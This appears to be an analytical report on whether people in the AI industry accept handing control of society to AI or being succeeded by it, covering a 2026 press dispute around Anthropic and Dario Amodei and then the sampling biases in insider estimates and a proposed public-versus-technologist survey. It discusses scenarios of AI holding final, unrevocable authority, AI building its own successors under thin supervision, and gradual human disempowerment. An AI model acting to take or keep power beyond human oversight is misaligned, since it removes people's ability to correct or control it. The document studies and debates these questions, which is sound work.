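The dispute that brought the claim to the mainstream press began in October 2026, when Scott Alexander published *Against Against Handover*, an essay defending the handover of control to AI. According to Parekh, Alexander objects to critics who conflate successionists with supporters of handover. He defines successionists as people who want AI to rule the Earth even at the expense of human interests, and he says that almost everyone in AI safety opposes them. Supporters of handover put human interests first but think that aligned AIs in positions of control may serve those interests best, a view Alexander finds plausible. His narrow definition of successionism leaves out anyone who would accept a gentle replacement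 of humanity that humans did not resist, which Alexander has said he could imagine accepting under certain conditions. The near-universal opposition he describes therefore applies only to the harsher version.

The essay presents five arrangements, with names such as "President Claude" and "Parliament of Angels". Teslo thinks Alexander prefers the fifth, "God", in which people first satisfy themselves that a godlike AI is fully aligned and then ask it to arrange the world as it sees fit. Teslo objects that nobody knows how people could ever do the first step. Much of the disagreement depends on whether they could. Readers who accept that the AI will do what is good for people have little left to object to except the loss of self-government, while those who think no test could be good enough will see the proposal as a gamble that people cannot undo. Alexander is a writer, not an AI developer,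 but Teslo considers him the most prominent intellectual in Silicon Valley.

The idea then spread quickly. On 16 November the venture capitalist Bill Gurley wrote on X that many people in AI believe humanity either should hand control to AI or inevitably will. A person can hold either belief without the other. Three days later, Williams (2026) argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that effective altruism was too entangled with AI companies and too willing to let AI take charge of the future.

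Two executives at rival companies began to distance themselves from the idea, without naming Anthropic. On 22 November Alexandr Wang of Meta posted that people should not accept a "handover" of society. Earlier that month Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that curing cancer would be "a terrible sales pitch" if it meant losing all agency over the future, as reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). Castro reports that at a New York Times conference Altman also called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea".

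Mills named Anthropic in a report that Axios published on 25 November. Mills wrote that executives elsewhere were objecting to an idea widely held at the company, that people should give up part of their decision-making to superintelligent AI. People familiar with internal discussions described a consensus "among some employees" that a safe transfer of authority was often better than fighting to keep it. Mills also cited an old company slide that had emerged in litigation and described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box." An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often called for human control of AI and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

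Amodei replied on X the same day. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to "surrender human free will" and wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO怒斥“让AI接管人类意志”说法荒谬，顺手讽刺同行全在演戏* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, he added that the case against autocracy applies word for word to government by AI, and that handing governance to AI is a bad idea. He distinguished this from delegating particular tasks to AI, such as designing a cancer drug. An Axios spokesperson told Castro that the outlet stood by its reporting and that the article had covered Anthropic's response at length.

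Both sides could be right on most points. Amodei's denial is about his own views, so it cannot disprove Mills's central claim about some employees, and the unnamed sources cannot disprove the denial. They clash over Amodei's earlier remarks, which Mills presented as evidence of a worldview. The Straits Times points out that Amodei's post did not address those remarks.

The remarks Mills lists are of different kinds. In a February interview with The New York Times, Amodei said that people would want AI to take over decisions on which lives and safety depend. That is delegation, and the argument for it is the same as for self-driving cars. He has also said that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be necessary to defend democracy if its adversaries deployed them first. Such weapons would give machines a terrible power, but people would still decide whether to go to war. In 2024 he predicted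 that AI systems would lead scientific research and give orders to humans, which concerns the workplace rather than government.

Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) comes much closer to handover. It describes, as one possibility, a future economy in which superintelligent AI distributes resources according to what it thinks is worth rewarding in humans. Deciding who gets what is one of a government's main functions, though Amodei said the distribution could follow from human values. According to Parekh, he also once named the Culture, a fictional civilisation run by benevolent AIs in Iain M. Banks's novels, as the closest picture of a good future. But Mills quotes him as saying that there will be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even when humans make worse decisions, which suggests he does not simply want the better decision-maker to rule.

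### Whether the denial settles anything

In a post of 5 December, Williams does not accept the denial, arguing that support for handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and that other Anthropic leaders have expressed it much more explicitly. One of them may be Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder who Parekh says expects a "handoff". But Brown could expect a handoff without wanting one, and he does not speak for Amodei, the chief executive. The inference from Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is reasonable, but he has now directly denied it, so a reader who still prefers it has to think that he has changed his mind or is hiding what he thinks.

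Mowshowitz believes Amodei's denial but doubts that it matters much. Mowshowitz found it consistent with Amodei's other public statements. The closest thing to an exception was a slide in a 2023 presentation about Anthropic's safety policy, which Mowshowitz doubts the company had fully approved. But every plan Mowshowitz knows of for living with superintelligence either amounts to handover, leads to something worse or would soon fall apart. The only other option is not to build it. A chief executive could therefore sincerely oppose handover while running a company whose work leads to it.

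Williams asks what Amodei believes, which only better evidence about Amodei could settle. Mowshowitz asks what the company's plan would lead to, which depends less on Amodei's beliefs than on whether people will be able to supervise AI that builds its own successors. The public record on that is mixed. Amodei wrote that "we may want limits" on such self-improvement, but did not say where they should be. He also wrote that Anthropic does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models fully autonomously. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic's stock market filing describes each version of Claude as directly speeding up work on the next, and that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of contributions to the company's code in September. This is compatible with close human supervision, but the supervisors have a great deal to check.

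roon, an OpenAI employee who posts under that pseudonym, makes a related point in a remark that Mowshowitz quotes. It is easy to oppose handoff in principle, roon writes, but for decades the organisations that did best were those that bet on machines, and whatever their original goals, they ended up giving more of themselves to the process. This is an account of gradual disempowerment by someone inside one of the companies, and it needs nobody to want the result.

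Lovely (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* that the dispute missed a more basic objection. Amodei insists that AI should answer to legitimate democratic processes, Lovely writes, but nobody voted to build it. When Amodei discussed letting representative governments contribute to Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, he said he would not do it yet because legislatures are slow. In September he told CBS that he could imagine some kind of joint oversight by elected governments, but that it would take years. Yet he has also written that powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2027. If both estimates are right, voters would get their say only after the decision to build it had been made. Lovely is certain that no public would choose to build such systems. No country has held a vote on this, but the objection does not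 depend on the result, because a technologist can reject rule by AI and still leave the public out of the decision to create an AI that could rule.

### What executives stand to gain

Any executive who disowned handover in November 2026 had something to gain by doing so. The idea is unpopular with voters, and Mills reports that some AI leaders are privately frustrated with talk of handing decisions to AI because they fear it feeds the backlash against their industry. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland and a possible presidential candidate, had just argued on an Axios programme that God gave humanity dominion over the Earth, "not to robots, not to agents." Amodei was defending a company whose shares had been on the market for a week. His rivals also had a reason to speak up, since opposing handover set them apart from the company that many saw as the leader. Mowshowitz thinks "top AI executives"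 in the Axios report mostly reflects a line that OpenAI often puts out.

Amodei made a similar accusation himself. He said that some chief executives talk about "human control and agency" or AI as "just a tool" without changing their products, and called this "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". He has a point, since OpenAI and Meta also sell systems that do more and more without supervision. But statements that require nothing of a company are weak evidence of its views, including Amodei's own statements. A commitment that restricts the company, such as a published limit on how much of its AI research it will let AI do, would be stronger evidence.

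Technologists also have incentives to sound more accepting than they are. A founder who predicts godlike AI is also telling investors that the company's product may be the most valuable ever made. Believing that the outcome is inevitable is convenient for anyone who builds something dangerous, because it implies that refusing would change nothing. A researcher whose colleagues all expect a handover may find it easier to go along with them. These incentives don't show that the believers are insincere, and Teslo, who has talked to many of them, is convinced that they are not marketing. Moravec had no AI company to promote when he described humanity fading away, and Sutton's prediction that people will lose their place would do little to promote a product.

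So some technologists do accept succession, at least a few of them are influential, and people in the industry read writers who defend handover. This evidence doesn't establish how many technologists agree with them. The "some employees" in the Axios report could be a dozen people or most of the company, and the leaders who denied wanting a handover may not speak for their staff. The 1,386 signatures don't settle the question either, because people on both sides of the dispute could have signed.

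## How selection and anecdote distort the comparison

Nobody has counted how many people in AI would accept handover or succession. Several writers have estimated the number from people they have met, read or heard about. Their estimates may be right, but none of them chose those people at random, and the errors this causes are regular enough to calculate.

### Where the insider estimates come from

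Teslo gives the only numerical estimate, that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports handover. Williams adds that Teslo thinks support is even higher inside the AI companies. Teslo's essay draws on conversations from the writer's first three weeks in San Francisco.

Conversations rarely support a range that narrow. Suppose Teslo had discussed handover with 40 safety workers picked at random, and 14 of them (35 per cent) had supported it. Because of chance alone, the true share could be anywhere from about 20 to 50 per cent. Narrowing the range to 30 to 40 per cent would take about 350 random interviews. Newcomers to a city also tend to meet people through one another, and friends often think alike. If the 40 people came from four groups of ten friends, and opinions within each group were mildly similar (a correlation of 0.2), the 40 conversations would give only about as much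 information as 14 independent ones. The true share could then be anywhere from about 10 to 60 per cent, which still rules out the idea that hardly anyone in these circles supports handover.

Teslo also writes that successionism does not seem popular or common. The two remarks are consistent, but a careless writer could easily combine the percentage from the remark about handover with the shocking idea in the remark about extinction, and report that a third of AI safety workers want humanity replaced.

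Williams's claim that handover is "mainstream" among effective altruists is harder to test because "mainstream" can mean either that most members of a movement hold a view or that members can defend it without losing their standing. Scott Alexander's essay defending handover is good evidence that people can defend it openly, but much weaker evidence of how many readers agreed. Williams made the claim in October, before Teslo's essay appeared, so the two judgements are separate. But the percentage comes only from Teslo, so a reader who finds it in both places has seen only one estimate. Both writers oppose handover, and Williams wants "humanists to take the lead" from effective altruists. Critics may notice supporters more readily than a neutral observer would, although they are also the people most likely to look for them.

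Evidence about AI company staff is thinner. Daniel Faggella reported that researchers from all the top Western labs came to his symposium on worthy successors. If there are six such labs, six guests would have been enough to make that true. Torres also quotes Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer and critic of the technology industry, who says he meets many people in AI who believe it would be good to wipe out humanity. He says some of them consider it unethical to have human babies, because a child might make them feel attached to the biological world. Lanier has spent decades in the industry. If he has met 2,000 people in the field and 2 per cent of them believe wiping out humanity would be good, he has met 40 such people and could honestly call that many.

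### Why a rare view can seem common

People with startling opinions get more attention than their colleagues. Suppose a share *p* of technologists hold a view, and writers quote each of them *r* times as often as they quote anyone else. The holders' share of all quotations, *q*, is then

*q* = *pr* / (*pr* + 1 − *p*)

If 3 per cent of technologists hold the view and writers quote them ten times as often as other technologists, they supply about 24 per cent of the quotations (0.30 / 1.27). A reader who judged by quotations would think the view about eight times as common as it is. If writers quoted them 32 times as often, the 3 per cent would supply about half the quotations.

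Tao Lin, a researcher on Anthropic's safeguards team, told Palisade Research, a group that studies the dangers of AI, that nearly everyone on Earth would become permanently unemployable and dependent on government welfare. He agreed that this would make people angry and added, "We live in a bubble. I won't meet those people." A clip of the interview went viral, and Teslo opened an essay with it to illustrate how a small, like-minded group at the frontier can lose touch with everyone else. That may well be a fair description of the group, but an interview with a colleague who answered with sympathy and a few caveats probably would not have spread. Lin was also forecasting what would happen to jobs. He did not say that he wanted AI to govern, though readers already worried about handover could easily hear it that way.

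Writers also repeat the same quotations, so many articles can reflect the view of one person. Larry Page's remarks at one party, for example, have appeared in a book, a biography, newspaper articles and several of Torres's essays.

Anyone who can guess *r* can rearrange the formula to estimate *p*, as *p* = *q* / (*q* + *r*(1 − *q*)). The table does this for an observer who finds that 35 per cent of the people who give an opinion on handover support it.

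| How often supporters speak up, compared with everyone else | True share of supporters |
|---|---|
| Half as often | 52% |
| Equally often | 35% |
| Three times as often | 15% |
| Ten times as often | 5% |

The same experience could therefore arise whether supporters are a small minority or a slight majority. Nobody has measured *r* for handover, and it probably varies with the setting. At a San Francisco party, someone with an elaborate theory of benevolent AI rule is likely to talk about it more than a colleague who has never thought much about it. In the public dispute of November 2026, supporters inside the companies mostly kept quiet, and the named executives readers heard from denied it, as Dario Amodei did in the post that Castro reported.

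### An audience that had already made up its mind

Selection can distort a proper questionnaire just as badly. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the audience's views. About 180 people attended. Of these, 129 filled in a questionnaire beforehand and 113 filled in the same one afterwards, and the analysis covers the 89 who did both.

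Before the talk, the median attendee put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similar disempowerment at between 40 and 60 per cent. Researchers asked almost the same question in AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave a median of 5 per cent. The mean was 50.5 per cent among attendees and 16.2 per cent among the researchers.

Some of that gap comes from how the question was asked. Kestin and Soares told attendees to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", which AI Impacts had not done. Someone who sees an even chance that governments will intervene, and who puts the risk at 50 per cent if they do not and 10 per cent if they do, would answer 50 per cent at Harvard and 30 per cent to AI Impacts. The Harvard form also offered seven ranges with "roughly a coin flip" in the middle, and unsure people often pick the middle of a scale. The researchers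 could write any number. AI also became far more capable in the two and a half years between the surveys, which could have made anyone more worried.

Another question avoids most of these problems because people in several groups responded to the same statement, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives had signed the statement in 2023.

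| Group | Date | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| American voters | July 2023 | 70% |
| Harvard undergraduates | 2024 | About 40% |
| Attendees before the Harvard talk | March 2026 | 93% |
| The same attendees after the talk | March 2026 | 96% |

The obvious difference between the voters and the attendees is that the attendees chose to go to a talk about a book whose title predicts everyone's death. Their high estimates did not come from studying the subject, since attendees who had heard little about the arguments gave roughly the same probabilities before the talk as those who had heard a great deal. Rising concern over time might explain part of the difference, but the undergraduates answered after the voters and were much less likely to agree.

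The hour-long talk then raised the average from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it, though ten people are too few for a firm conclusion. The 34-point gap between the two surveys' averages existed before Soares began to speak.

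These are forecasts, but a gathering can attract people who accept AI succession as easily as people who are alarmed by it. Faggella called his event "Worthy Successor: AI and the Future After Humankind". If he had polled his guests on whether they would accept succession, the share saying yes would probably have been much higher than among AI researchers, even if every guest had answered honestly.

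### Asking the leaders of AI safety

In February 2026, the organisers of a small summit for leading figures in existential risk and AI safety asked them for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25 per cent, the mean was 34 per cent, and answers ranged from 5 to 95 per cent. The median was well below that of the Harvard audience. The two questions differed, but the gap suggests that people who come to hear a frightening argument can be more alarmed than people who work on the problem.

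The organisers did not ask whether any form of disempowerment would be acceptable, but some attendees touched on it while explaining their numbers. One did not count a future in which today's humans are gone but their considered preferences still have a major influence. Another did not count a future in which people deliberately empower a successor species that keeps many of their values. Neither said such a future would be welcome, but both evidently thought it different in kind from the disaster the question was about. Many members of the public would surely call either future a loss of control. If other attendees reasoned the same way, the 25 per cent leaves out some of the futures in dispute over handover, but two comments from 59 people are too few to tell how many did.

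After the organisers published the results, a critic objected that they had invited people partly because those people already shared a cluster of ideas. They had then given the guests memos by prominent members of the cluster, polled them, and presented the results as the opinion of the field's leaders. The critic guessed that the guests represented about 30 per cent of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. Of the 59 people surveyed, 43 favoured putting more of the field's resources into preventing people from using AI to seize power. This was the strongest agreement in the survey, and several widely read memos had argued for it. An organiser granted that an event about existential risk selects for people who worry about it, but thought that many had probably answered before reading the memos. One attendee estimated, without saying which, that about half of the field's five main schools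 of thought had decent representation.

The objection would matter a great deal to a poll about handover if support varies between schools. For example, 40 per cent of one school might support handover, compared with 10 per cent of everyone else. If that school made up 30 per cent of the field but 70 per cent of the guests, a poll at the summit would show 31 per cent support, while support in the whole field would be 19 per cent.

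An older survey is a real example of the same effect. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* describes a questionnaire sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, of whom 44 replied. On average, they put the risk from AI systems that do not do what their makers intended at about 40 per cent. At least five of the 44 worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation that Soares runs, and their average was 80 per cent. Without those five, the overall average would have been 35 per cent.

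Around the same time, another team surveyed 75 people from an overlapping set of organisations. Only one of the 43 who named an employer worked at MIRI. The average answer was 23 per cent, even though the question also covered deliberate misuse of AI, which should have raised the answers. The format may also have lowered them. The team offered a list of possible answers, 14 of them below 10 per cent and only two above 90, which could have made low numbers look normal.

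The survey of 44 people had a response rate of 38 per cent, far higher than those of the large surveys of published researchers. The higher rate did little to make it representative of the field, because its results depended so much on which organisations received the questionnaire.

### People who do not answer

Suppose that a survey team invites a random sample of AI company employees and asks whether they would accept handover. Fifteen per cent reply, the same rate as in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, and 10 per cent of those say yes. The true share among everyone invited is

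0.15 × 10% + 0.85 × *b*

where *b* is the share who would have said yes among the people who did not reply. If none of them would have, the true share is 1.5 per cent. If all of them would have, it is 86.5 per cent. The survey on its own cannot narrow this range, and more invitations would not help unless a larger proportion of people answered.

The extremes are hardly believable. It is more realistic to assume that people who ignored the invitation are between half and twice as likely to accept handover as those who answered, which puts *b* between 5 and 20 per cent and the true share between about 6 and 18.5 per cent. For the lower figure to be right, 26 per cent of supporters and 14 per cent of everyone else would have to answer the survey; for the higher, 8 per cent of supporters and 17 per cent of everyone else. Differences of that size could easily arise if the invitation mentioned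 AI taking over.

If 12 per cent of the public accepted handover in a matching survey, the employees could be anywhere from half to one and a half times as accepting as the public. But if 40 per cent of the public accepted it, the employees would be much less accepting even at their upper limit of 18.5 per cent. Nonresponse therefore matters less when the measured gap is larger.

The Harvard event had a much better response rate, so the limits on what the whole audience thought are more useful. Among the 89 people in the analysis, about half of those who attended, 57 per cent put the risk from AI at 40 per cent or higher before the talk. The share of all attendees with that view would be 28 per cent if none of the others agreed and 79 per cent if they all did. So more than a quarter of the audience held a view that was rare among the researchers AI Impacts surveyed.

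### Views that people keep to themselves

The errors described so far mostly make acceptance look more common than it is, but concealment can make it look less common. Most Americans reject rule by AI, so an employee who admits to favouring it risks embarrassing an employer and angering friends and relatives. If 20 per cent of a company's staff accept handing control to AI and half of them deny it to a pollster, the survey will show 10 per cent.

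Social pressure can also work the other way, since people in a circle where accepting handover seems sophisticated may go along with it to avoid looking naive. If 20 per cent sincerely accept handover and a tenth of the rest pretend to, 28 per cent will seem to accept it in private conversation. A journalist asking the same people to speak on the record might find only 10 per cent. Teslo's impression from private conversations and the steady public denials could therefore both come from one group whose opinions never changed.

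There is very little direct evidence on how often AI insiders hide their views, and some of it shows them hiding caution rather than acceptance. *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* quotes an employee of a top AI company as privately willing to sign a 2025 statement against building superintelligence, but afraid of how it would affect his career. None of the chief executives of the American frontier companies signed the statement when it was offered to them, although Amodei, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all signed the 2023 statement on extinction. An employee like this would look more accepting in public than he is, so adjusting the surveys upwards for hidden supporters without also adjusting for hidden opponents could make them less accurate.

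People also sometimes understate their forecasts. After the results of the survey of 44 came out, one researcher recalled unintentionally giving lower probabilities than usual for the arrival of advanced AI when talking to people who might be put off by high ones. The same researcher had felt uneasy about writing down a high estimate of the risk even in a survey they remembered as anonymous. If many people did this, anonymous surveys should give higher estimates than signed statements. The survey of 44 did produce higher figures than most earlier published estimates, but three other anonymous surveys had produced notably lower ones. Concealment may have played some part, but differences in who responded explain the results at least as well.

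Accepting AI rule probably carries more stigma than giving a high estimate of risk, so people may hide it more. Pollsters have methods for drawing out hidden views without exposing individuals, but nobody has published results from using them on this question. Without such results, it is easy to interpret silence to suit an argument. Dean Ball calls the consensus he describes "silent", and Williams does not believe Amodei's denial. Either of them may be right. But if admission, silence and denial all count as evidence that insiders accept handover, nothing an insider says could count against that claim.

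### What insiders believe about one another

Even people inside a field can misjudge what their colleagues think, because they hear the confident ones more often and may take everyone else's silence as agreement. Ball says there is an industry-wide consensus, while Mowshowitz reports that Jan Leike disavows it. Ball and Leike cannot both be right about the whole industry, though each could be right about the people he talks to.

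*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 experts about how human-level AI might arrive and what could go wrong. Many held what the interviewer called traditional views, such as that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI. But the interviewer met more opposition to these views than expected, and concluded that the field is more divided on important questions than an outsider might infer. Seventeen interviews are too few to measure that division, but they cast doubt on any account in which AI safety workers all think alike.

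Some people predicted the results of the survey of 44 beforehand, which gives a small test of how well insiders know their own field. One participant expected the median answer to the first question, on the risk from doing too little safety research, to be 10 per cent. The median was 20, the same as the participant's own answer, and the participant could not later remember why they had expected others to give lower numbers. Another forecaster also guessed too low. These are only two people, and they misjudged views on risk, not acceptance, but the mistake is easy to make because each knew their own opinion and had to guess everyone else's from what colleagues were willing to say aloud.

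Such mistakes could affect what companies do, as well as what outsiders believe about them. An employee who thinks all their colleagues welcome handover has little reason to object to it at work, and the colleagues, hearing no objection, may assume the employee welcomes it too.

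## Designing a survey that measures the gap

Nobody has yet asked the public and the people who build AI the same questions about handover and succession. Most of the work would be ordinary polling, but it would be hard to reach the staff of AI companies and to word the questions so that both groups understand them the same way.

### Choosing the groups

A survey team first decides which groups to compare and finds a sampling frame for each, which is the list from which it invites people.

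For the public, the survey needs a probability sample, which the textbook chapter *Sampling* defines as one where every member of the population has a known chance of selection. Pollsters usually get one by paying for time on a randomly recruited panel such as NORC's. Volunteer panels, like the one Dreksler and colleagues used, are cheaper but can contain too many people who know AI well.

For published researchers, the sampling frame is a list of conference authors. Addresses printed on old papers stop working, as Grace and colleagues found, but conference organisers have current ones. In July 2026 the organisers of ICML sent a questionnaire to its reviewers and the chairs who supervise them, and about 1,300 reviewers answered within two weeks, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026). Only 72 per cent of those reviewers were also authors at the conference, so a team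 that wanted authors would have to filter out the rest. Because organisers also decide which papers are accepted, some invitees may hesitate to tell them anything embarrassing.

Employees of leading AI companies are the hardest to reach, and the team must first decide which companies count. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal for a conditional walkout that would include a survey of researchers, suggests OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. A team comparing staff with the American public should either leave out Alibaba and DeepSeek, which are Chinese, or poll the Chinese public as well.

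| Route to company staff | Advantage | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The company forwards the invitation | It reaches everyone on the payroll | The company may refuse, and staff may assume that their employer reads the answers |
| The team collects names from papers and professional profiles | It needs nobody's permission | It misses people who publish nothing and keep no profile |
| Staff pass the invitation to colleagues | People trust the sender | Friends think alike, and nobody knows how many people received it |
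| The team writes to people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* | Their names and employers are easy to find | Everyone on the list already shares an opinion about the speed of AI |

The second route is probably the best start, with the first added wherever a company agrees. The signatories make a poor sampling frame, but they are useful for checking whether the sample is biased. If 15 per cent of a company's staff signed the statement but 40 per cent of its respondents say they did, the sample over-represents people who worry about the speed of AI.

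The team can sample AI safety workers from the staff lists of the field's charities and institutes, as long as no single organisation supplies a large share of the names. It should ask every technologist whether they work mainly on safety and whether they consider themselves effective altruists, because both groups also appear in the other sampling frames.

The last group consists of professionals outside AI who are as educated as the technologists. Without it, a gap between AI researchers and the public might only be a gap between people with doctorates and everyone else. Chemists and civil engineers who publish papers would be a good match for conference authors, and engineers at large companies outside AI would be a good match for company staff. Choosing professionals because they have opinions about AI would defeat the purpose. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National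 Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that its respondents were very confident that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. They are educated and work outside AI, but many of them think about threats for a living. Even a random sample of 111 people would have a margin of error of about nine points.

### Inviting and paying people

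Every group should get the same invitation, such as "A ten-minute survey about technology and the future." It should not mention takeover, extinction or control, because then the people with the strongest views will answer first.

The team can't hide the subject for long, because participants have to know roughly what they are agreeing to. The ICML team described its study before asking for consent. Some people will leave at that point, and the team should count them by group. If 20 per cent of the public and 5 per cent of the engineers leave when they learn that the survey is about AI governing people, the remaining groups are no longer comparable, even if the invitations were similar.

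Telling people a survey's purpose seems to have little effect on their answers once they have started. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson repeated five experiments with over 12,000 participants and told a random selection of them what the researchers were trying to show. The results stayed the same. But this finding doesn't cover whether stating the purpose affects who leaves at the consent page.

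Payment motivates company staff less than it does academics. Anthropic spends more than $100,000 a month per employee, according to *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026). That is about $590 an hour over a 170-hour month, so a $50 payment equals what the company spends on about five minutes of an employee's time. Keeping the questionnaire short probably helps more. The ICML questionnaire took the median respondent 9.2 minutes. The team could also offer a donation to the respondent's chosen charity, but this might appeal most to effective altruists, whose numbers the survey has to measure accurately. The team can test for this by offering the donation to a random half of the invitees and cash to the rest.

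Reminders bring in more answers and also help estimate the views of people who never reply. Suppose 14 per cent of the people who reply at once accept handover, compared with 11 per cent of those who reply after one reminder and 8 per cent of those who need three. Acceptance among people who never reply is then probably no higher than 8 per cent. The trend can't prove this, but using it is better than assuming that they resemble the people who replied.

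### Keeping forecast, evaluation and preference apart

Researchers have already asked separate questions about a single topic in surveys on narrower subjects. The questionnaire in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) includes one item on whether human doctors will still be better than AI at managing treatment in 10 to 20 years and another on whether the respondent would still want a human doctor, so a person can answer no to the first and yes to the second.

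For *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), 1,100 people rated a long list of scenarios on how much they expected each one, how risky and how beneficial it would be, and how positive or negative they found it. On average, respondents leaned towards expecting an AI that humans can no longer control (+18 per cent) and against expecting an AI that makes political decisions (−17 per cent), but they disliked both about equally (−46 and −50 per cent). A poll that mixed what people expect with how they feel about it would have made this pattern harder to see.

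The same ratings show the problem with a scale that has no fixed points. On average, respondents rated an AI that destroys humanity (−43 per cent) slightly less negatively than one that decides on hiring and firing (−46 per cent). Hardly anyone can have meant that the second is worse, so perhaps people who found the first scenario absurd chose something near the middle. Respondents need to know what the two ends of the scale stand for.

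A handover survey would start with four short descriptions:

| Future | Sample wording |
|---|---|
| Human control | AI systems do most of the work, and do it better than people could. Elected humans keep the final say over laws, taxes and war, and can switch any system off. |
| Handover | Everyone alive today lives on in safety and comfort. In a fair vote, people have given an AI system the final say over laws, taxes and war. Nobody can overrule it or take that power back. |
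| Succession without extinction | AI systems run the economy, do the science and settle other planets. Humans live on in safety on Earth, but nothing they do makes much difference to the future. |
| Succession with extinction | AI systems run the economy, do the science and settle other planets. Over two centuries people choose to have fewer children, until no humans are left. Nobody forces or harms anyone. |

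None of the descriptions contains the words "takeover", "utopia" or "successor", and all involve an AI that works as intended. They leave out the paperclip future, which almost nobody would defend. A team that also wants to study revocable handover can replace the last sentence of the second description with "A majority can take that power back at any time."

Respondents see the descriptions in random order and answer the same questions about each:

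- **Forecast.** "How likely is it, from 0 to 100 per cent, that the world will one day look like this?"
- **Evaluation.** "How good would this future be, if 0 means that everyone dies and nothing replaces them, and 100 is the best future you can imagine?"

Two preference questions then follow.

- **Free choice.** "If you could have any one of these four futures, which would you choose?"
- **Forced choice.** "Suppose only two futures are possible. In one, an AI has the final say and everyone is safe. In the other, people try to keep the final say, and there is a 30 per cent chance that AI kills everyone. Which would you choose?"

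Together these questions separate resigned people, who would pick human control in the free choice, from successionists, who would not. If the team varies the 30 per cent risk, it can also measure how much someone dislikes handover. Someone who sticks with human control at a 30 per cent risk of extinction, switches to the AI at 60 per cent, and counts extinction as zero values handover between 40 and 70 per cent as much as safe human control. The team could then find that technologists and the public have the same switching point even though their forecasts differ.

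The free choice should also come before the forced choice, because reading about a 30 per cent chance of death may frighten respondents and affect their next answer. The forecasts should come last for the same reason.

### Fixing the facts

Some respondents will refuse to believe the description. A safety researcher who thinks a benevolent AI ruler is impossible may rate the handover future as if it included the disaster he expects. Instructions such as "Assume it is certain that everyone survives" are meant to prevent this. Thomas Dietterich's objection to AI Impacts' assumptions suggests that some experts will decline to answer on those terms, so the team should offer the option "I can't answer on that assumption" and publish how many people chose it.

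Measuring how consciousness affects acceptance requires an experiment. A random half of the respondents read "These AI systems have feelings, as surely as other people do", and the other half read "These AI systems have no feelings or experiences of any kind." The difference in acceptance between the two halves should be the effect of consciousness.

If only half the respondents read that an AI has feelings, they may also conclude that it is kinder. *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) showed that when researchers change one fact in a story, respondents also change their beliefs about other facts. Stating in both versions that the AI treats people well would help, but Dafoe and colleagues found that such details correct only the beliefs they mention and closely related ones. The team should therefore ask respondents afterwards how kind, honest and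 powerful they imagined the AI to be. If the two halves differ on kindness, the experiment has not isolated the effect of consciousness.

### Words that mean different things

To an engineer, "control" can mean that a system does what its operator tells it, while to a member of the public it can mean that people like them have a say. An AI that perfectly obeys one company's chief executive is fully under control in the first sense but not at all in the second. "Replace" is also ambiguous, since engineers routinely replace parts and software, while other people hear a threat to their job or their species. Headline writers also swap terms that mean different things. The Axios article by Mills carries one headline about surrendering "human agency" and another about surrendering "human free will".

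*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that in the 2023 round of the Sentience Institute's public survey, 47.9 per cent agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction and 57.2 per cent agreed that humanity will be able to control powerful AI. If the same people answered both items, at least 5 per cent agreed with both, which is an odd result. They may have pictured humans using a well-controlled AI to kill everyone, or they may have agreed with whatever they read. The institute defined technical terms such as "large language model" on every page that used them, and left subjective ones such as "suffering" undefined. "Control" needs more care than either kind of term, because defining it would not reveal whether people had understood it differently.

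The team can begin by asking a dozen people from each group to think aloud while answering. For the main survey, it can use anchoring vignettes, which King, Murray and colleagues (2004) developed in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* for respondents who interpret the same question differently. Everyone rates the same few short cases on the scale used for their own answer, so if one group rates all the cases higher, that group is using the scale differently. According to the guide *Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), public records can sometimes serve this purpose, for example by showing whether people who say they voted really did, but no record shows whether someone truly accepts rule by AI.

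In this invented example, an engineer and a nurse rate how much control people have in each of three cases, from 1 (none) to 5 (complete).

| Item | Engineer | Nurse |
|---|---|---|
| An AI runs a country's power grid. Nobody else knows how to run it any more. | 2 | 1 |
| An AI sets a city's budget. The council can end the arrangement with a year's notice. | 3 | 2 |
| An AI picks each patient's drugs. Doctors can overrule any choice but seldom do. | 4 | 3 |
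| **Own view:** how much control should people keep over the most powerful AI? | 4 | 4 |

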